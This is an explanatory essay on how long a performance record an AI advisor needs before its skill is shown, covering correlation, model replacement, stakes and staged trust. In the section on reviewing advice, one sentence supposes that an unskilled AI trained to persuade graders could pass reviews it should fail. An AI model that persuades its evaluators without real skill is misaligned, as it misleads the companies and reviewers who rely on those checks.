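A stock-picking AI that holds each share for a year needs a ten-year record if its edge is 0.2, but few stock-pickers are that good. If a typical share's yearly return relative to the index has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an edge of 0.2 means beating the index by six points a year. An AI that beats it by two points a year has an edge of 0.067 and needs an 88-year record. The years-needed formula gives the same answer for this AI, whose information ratio would be about 0.3.

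An AI that trades every week could build its record faster, if its edge is larger than the extra trading costs. Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, warns that an AI may correctly detect a pattern in prices and still earn nothing from it after costs and changes in the market. The record should therefore show returns after costs, not just how often the AI correctly predicted the direction of a price.

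An AI advisor on ten-year strategy needs a century-long record to show skill. Even if it advised on thousands of decisions today and all the results arrived in ten years, they would have only a 14% chance of revealing an edge of 0.2.

The most promising way to shorten the required century of records is to reduce the correlation. An AI could advise hospitals, farms and shipping companies in dozens of countries at the same time, which no human consultant can do. If this reduced the correlation from 0.05 to 0.01, two ten-year batches would be enough in principle. However, they would measure the AI's average skill across all those fields, so a shipping company would still not know how good the AI's shipping advice was.

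### Overlapping periods and competing systems

Starting a new batch of ten-year decisions every year does little to shorten the record an advisor needs, because the batches overlap. Over thirty years, an advisor could complete 21 batches instead of three, but a batch that runs from 2026 to 2036 shares nine years with one that runs from 2027 to 2037. If each year's luck is independent of the others', a simple average of the 21 batches is only as informative as 2.5 separate ones. That is worse than using three consecutive batches, because the average counts the middle years more often than the first and last ones.

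Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing AI forecasters on several separate periods. They add that the forecasts must start on different dates as well as resolve on different dates. If an AI makes all its forecasts in September 2024, the American presidential election that November could affect the questions for both 2025 and 2026. With different start dates, the election is an unknown in only one of the periods.

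Someone who tests many systems and picks the best also needs a longer record. With ten candidates, a simple correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which raises the required record from ten periods to 17. With 100 candidates, it rises to 24. The top scorer in a single period deserves particular suspicion because, as Paleka and colleagues explain, a model that treated one election result as certain and based all its other forecasts on it would have a good chance of coming first and an equally good chance of failing badly. Correcting for the number of candidates also does not protect against a manufactured record.

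### When the developer replaces the model

AI developers often replace a model within months. If a stock-picking model is replaced after six months, none of its one-year picks will have a result by then. Users may never have enough evidence to judge a model unless they also count the records of earlier versions, but if they count those records in full, they are assuming that the new version is equally good.

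Safety regulators face the same choice when a company replaces a medical device or a railway control system. In the United States, a company can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a modified system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much such a comparison can establish in the worst case. Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and an engineer is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The expected failure rate of the new system could still be as high as about 10%, because if the engineer is wrong, the new system might fail every time.

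The Ariane 5 rocket is an example of misplaced confidence. Its engineers reused a navigation unit that had worked on Ariane 4 because they believed the new flights would be no harder on it. A software failure in the unit destroyed the rocket on its first flight.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as the starting belief about the new one. Doing so is too optimistic even when the engineer is certain the new system is better, because successful tests then raise confidence faster than a cautious engineer could justify.

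Partial credit avoids both extremes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, so a thousand winter trips without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Each further winter trip adds less, because more winter driving cannot remove the assessor's doubt about how the seasons compare. The car's software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

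An earlier version's record sometimes does almost nothing to shorten the record a new version needs. In one case in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a version of a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor is 80% confident that the next version is safer, but that version still needs 69 million miles of its own to support a very demanding safety claim.

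These studies concern rare failures, whereas an advisor's skill is an average over many noisy results. A simple calculation shows how pooling might work for an advisor. Suppose that the edge changes at random from one version to the next, with a standard deviation of s. A record of n independent outcomes from the previous version is then worth

n / (1 + n × s²)

outcomes from the current one. If s is 0.1, 200 old outcomes are worth 67 new ones, and even an unlimited record is worth only 100.

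If an AI's advice takes three months to prove right or wrong and its developer replaces it every six months, each version completes two periods. At a correlation of 0.05, those periods provide at most 40 independent outcomes. If the edge never changes, five versions together provide the 200 outcomes that the test needs, after two and a half years. If s is 0.05, the combined record of the current version and all its predecessors is never worth more than about 148 outcomes. If s is 0.1, the limit is 86. Pooling can therefore at least double the evidence about the current version, but it may never provide enough for the usual test.

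But nobody knows s for the next version. A developer may change a model's training in a way that affects its advice far more than any earlier update did. Newer models aren't always better at a given task, as Merrill and colleagues found with long-range forecasts of measles outbreaks. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that in engineering, a long record for an old system makes estimates slower to adjust to the new one. It recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to have affected reliability.

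Users can also compare the two versions by asking both for advice on the same decisions. If their advice matches 95% of the time, most of the old record still applies, and reviewers can concentrate on the 5% where the versions disagree. This comparison takes hours instead of years, but it shows only how much the advice has changed, not whether it has improved.

### Wait for the record, or rely on the AI in proportion

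One response to these numbers is to wait to rely on an AI until it has a sufficient record. The opposing view is that people should rely on it as much as the stakes and their belief in its skill justify, because they already treat human advisors this way. The fund managers in Baks and colleagues' study had an average record of 51 months, and investors trusted them with their savings. A company that hires a strategy consultant is unlikely to have seen 196 independent outcomes of the consultant's ten-year plans. If people demand such a record only from AI, they could end up choosing a worse human advisor whose skill is equally unproven.

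But a missing record is less dangerous with a human advisor. A bad consultant misleads a few clients, while one AI model can give the same bad advice to thousands of companies at once. Spiro found that the three models he tested tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, so consulting several of them may not correct the error. He found no clear sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had adopted the models' mistakes, but his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one he estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

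*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that a decision not to use an AI system also needs evidence. Most studies of people making decisions with AI last a single session, so there is little long-term evidence for or against using one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes matching the evidence required to the developer's claims about its system. A developer selling long-term personal advice would need evidence from long-term use, but would not have to rule out every possible harm before release.

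How long the record must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a company thinks an AI advisor has a 60% chance of being skilled. Compared with the company's usual plan, following a skilled advisor gains $1 million on average. The loss from following an unskilled one depends on how easily the company can change course.

| Decision | Average loss if the AI is unskilled | Expected result at 60% belief | Belief needed to break even | Independent outcomes needed |
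|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, such as a trial in one shop | $0.3 million | +$0.48 million | 23% | none |
| Costly to reverse, such as a new product line | $2 million | −$0.2 million | 67% | about 14 |
| Irreversible, such as selling the main business | $20 million | −$7.4 million | 95% | about 130 |

For instance, the expected result for the product line is 60% of $1 million minus 40% of $2 million. The last column assumes that a skilled advisor has an edge of 0.2 and an unskilled one has none. Each independent outcome then typically adds 0.02 to the logarithm of the odds that the AI is skilled.

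The company should follow the AI's advice about the shop immediately, even though the AI has no record. For the product line, one batch of about 50 decisions would typically be enough at a correlation of 0.05. Selling the main business would require seven batches, which would take 70 years if each batch takes ten. Whether an AI needs a long record or none may therefore depend on the decision.

The conclusions in this example depend on the initial 60%, which someone has to choose without a record. If the true figure were 20%, even the trial in the shop would lose money on average. The usual plan can also be irreversible, as when a company that declines to buy a piece of land loses it to a competitor. Averages also don't account for the possibility of ruin, which would justify a stricter standard for the third decision.

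### Checking advice before its outcome arrives

Reviewing an AI's reasoning can raise or lower that initial belief without waiting for outcomes. Suppose that 90% of skilled advisors would pass a review and 50% of unskilled ones would. A pass raises the company's belief that the advisor is skilled from 60% to 73%, about as much as 29 independent outcomes would. At a correlation of 0.05, no single ten-year batch could provide that much evidence. Even a review that passes half of the unskilled advisors could be more informative than a decade of results.

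Nobody can measure how often skilled and unskilled advisors pass review on ten-year advice until the outcomes are known. A fluent but unskilled AI may pass more often than reviewers expect, particularly if its training rewarded it for persuading graders. Reviewers may also get worse at judging advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites research in which AI support improved people's performance but made them worse at judging their own accuracy.

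Some advice is easier to review than other advice. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose their next step in long tasks, uses a scale for how far ahead an observer would have to see to know which step was right. At one end, the observer can tell from something already visible, such as an error message. Further along, the observer has to run a quick test. At the far end, the observer can tell only from much later work or the final result. A company could sort an AI's recommendations the same way and require a long record only for those at the far end. However, the study's raters know the right answer before they use the scale, and many choices look more obvious in hindsight.

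A company can also ask for advice in steps that it can check early. For a factory plan, it could check the predicted permit date after six months, the construction cost after two years and the first orders after three, rather than waiting ten years to judge the plan. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people would hand long tasks to AI, suggests that AI systems should produce rough drafts, complete a small test run of the whole task and check in at agreed points. The paper presents these suggestions as hypotheses, and the tasks it covers are ones such as writing a literature review.

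Bosse and colleagues tested an AI on questions that resolved within about three months. When it broke the questions into smaller ones before answering, its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a statistically significant gain of about 6%. This suggests that splitting questions improves forecasts somewhat, but it doesn't test whether accurate early steps identify good ten-year plans.

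### Raising the stakes in stages

Another approach, long used in aviation, is to start with small decisions and allow larger ones as the record grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that there might be about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. No test program could justify confidence in that many flights in advance. But regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, and those months provide evidence for the next six.

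*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how long each stage can be. The method starts with the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous fault. After a period without an accident, it calculates how much further the system can operate with the assessor 95% confident that no accident will happen, assuming the worst about everything else. The table applies these results to an AI advisor that has made 100 decisions without a serious failure.

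| Confidence beforehand that the AI has no dangerous fault | Further decisions with 95% confidence of no serious failure |
|---|---|
| 7% | 4 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 82% | 100 |
| 92% | 500 |
| 95% | 10,000 |

At each stage, a company with 50% confidence beforehand can extend its total use of the AI by only a fifth, while one with 92% confidence can multiply it by six. Most of the confidence needed for rapid expansion must therefore come from reviews and tests before the record begins. If the company also uses the AI more every month, it reaches the end of each stage sooner. Bishop and colleagues show that where each year of a clean record would cover five more years at a constant rate of use, it covers less than a year and a half if use has grown steadily from zero and continues to grow.

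The method assumes failures are independent, which is doubtful when one recession could ruin many plans. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead, in the worst case, to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". An advisor that has made 100 decisions in one calm year has had far fewer than 100 independent chances to fail.

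Researchers also disagree about whether a clean record should be enough to justify the next stage. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving cars, argues that expanding their use on this basis alone exposes the public to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. It proposes basing each expansion on a structured argument that the car is safe, with the record as only part of the evidence. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept more uncertainty at the start. They would allow a car on the road if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from its use can quickly reduce the remaining doubt.

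A self-driving car provides immediate feedback because a crash is obvious at once. An AI whose advice takes ten years to prove right or wrong could make hundreds of bad recommendations before the first one visibly fails. A company that counted the years without failure as successes would trust the AI with larger decisions too early. It could instead limit the total money that depends on AI advice whose outcome is still unknown. This would limit the damage from a bad advisor but also keep a good one's role small for the first ten years.
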